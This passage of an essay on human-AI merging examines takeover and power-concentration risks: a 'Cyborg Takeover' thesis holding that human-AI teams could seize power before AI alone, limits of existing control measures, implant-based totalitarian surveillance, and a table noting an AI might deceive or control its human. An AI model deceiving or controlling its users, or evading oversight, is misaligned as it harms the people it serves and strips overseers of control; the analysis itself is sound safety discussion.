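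Some advocates of merging may not want power to stay with people. In October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. Musk did not say in the post what would happen to people afterwards, but Altman had used the image of a bootloader to describe the outcome that merging was supposed to prevent.

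Power could also become concentrated through the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues described. A researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* calls this loss "a civilization-scale problem". Merging might protect those who merged, because employers and governments would still need them. It would not protect people who could not afford to merge or did not want to, and it might make them easier to ignore.

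In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be smaller when information leaks, when rivals share standards and when they need one another's products, and larger when each win makes the next one easier. Farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Information could leak more easily from hybrids than from a secret AI project, because hybrids' human members change jobs and talk to friends. If thousands of groups had similar AI systems, they could also keep one another in check, much as Weyl hopes institutions will. But an AI that helped its owner build the next AI would tend to widen the gap, because each lead would produce a bigger one.

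### The "Cyborg Takeover" thesis

Most writing about the dangers of AI assumes that a machine working alone would be the first system capable of seizing power. Soundar and alkjash (2026), in *Cyborg Takeover*, think that a closely integrated team of people and AI will probably reach dangerous levels of capability sooner. They label the essay "paranoid speculation". They also make these claims:

- Earlier writing about cyborgs concentrated on the good that people could do with them and paid too little attention to the danger, especially of a takeover.
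- Alignment and control measures for pure AI are not enough for cyborgs.
- Cyborgs could become more capable even during a pause in AI research, as more people adopted AI and the interfaces improved.

Soundar and alkjash begin with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and were surprised that Alpöge and Claude found it first. Mathematicians generally regard ChatGPT as better than Claude at mathematical research, and one public list credits it with about four times as many results. OpenAI also has a professional mathematics team, whereas Alpöge seems to have worked on mathematics in his spare time. The result suggests that a good partnership can sometimes beat a stronger AI, but it is only one success, in a field where nobody was working against Alpöge.

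The claim that teams will be dangerous first follows almost directly from the idea of a cyborg period. If people and AI together outperform AI alone at something dangerous, they will reach any given level of skill at it earlier. How much earlier depends on how much the person adds. If adding a person makes an AI 1.5 times as capable, and AI doubles in capability every year, the team is about seven months ahead of the AI alone. If the person makes it ten times as capable, the team is more than three years ahead. In fields like chess, where the person adds nothing, the team has no lead.

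Existing safety measures might also not be enough. Developers try to make an AI do what its user wants, within limits, and watch for signs that it is pursuing its own goals. But a cyborg's dangerous goals could come from the human. A person also starts with a legal identity, money and other people's trust, which a machine would first have to acquire.

There are good reasons to doubt that one cyborg could take over. People sleep, quarrel with their accomplices and can go to prison, and many other groups will have similar tools. Engelbart's team had the best tools of its day and did not pull ahead of anyone. But that comparison weakens as AI does more of the work, and rivals only help prevent a takeover if none of them gets far ahead.

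The claim about a pause matters most for the merger debate. McCoy wants developers to slow AI while people enhance themselves. If Soundar and alkjash are right, that enhancement might itself produce something dangerous. It would probably be less dangerous than an uncontrolled superintelligence, since the AI inside each hybrid would stop improving. But a pause would have to limit the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

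### Implants and totalitarian rule

A government could abuse implants whether or not they made anyone more intelligent. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that brain-computer interfaces would help totalitarian states monitor people's thoughts as well as their words and actions, and use brain stimulation to punish dissenting thoughts or even remove them. Rafferty considered the existential risk comparable to that of nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing a good future, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count. A later version of the paper, Rafferty (2021), particularly emphasizes stimulation.

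No present implant could do this. Training the software usually requires long sessions with a cooperative user, and nobody can remove a political opinion with an electrode. Implanting a whole population would also require brain surgery on millions of people, though a state might not need to implant everyone. Dictators often fall when soldiers or officials turn against them, so a regime might gain a great deal from implanting a few thousand guards, generals and ministers. Devices that work through the intact skull would remove the need for surgery.

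Read-only implants would prevent punishment by stimulation and the takeover by an AI that niplav describes, but they would still allow surveillance. To prevent surveillance, users would have to control their data, and the law would have to forbid anyone from requiring an implant for a job or a government service. Democracies could pass such laws while only patients have implants and few companies or officials have much to lose. These laws would not restrain a state that was already totalitarian, which could copy the technology once others had developed it.

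This risk is a problem for Ball's argument, because he saw merging as a way to avoid the surveillance that limits on AI would require. If Rafferty is right, the technology that merges people with AI would also give governments a better surveillance tool than any they have had.

### When a hybrid would reduce the danger

A hybrid could make an intelligence explosion safer, but only under conditions that merging alone does not create. If any of these conditions is not met, much of the danger shifts elsewhere.

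| Condition | Where the danger moves if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| The AI does not work against its human before they merge | Into the human, whom the AI can deceive or control |
| The system cannot train a more capable successor until people have had time to understand the present one | To the next model, which people approve without understanding |
| Rivals follow the same rule, and outsiders can check | To whichever developer drops its humans first |
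| People can disconnect, and often make decisions without the AI | Into the person's values, which may change without anyone noticing |
| Many people share control of the hybrids, and those who have not merged can overrule them | From a machine that rules everyone to a few people who do |

A company could meet all these conditions with staff who use ordinary computers. An implant might help with the second, if it let people understand a new model sooner and the company did not use the time saved to go faster. But the implant would make the fourth harder to meet, because people can stop using a computer much more easily than they can stop using part of their own mind.
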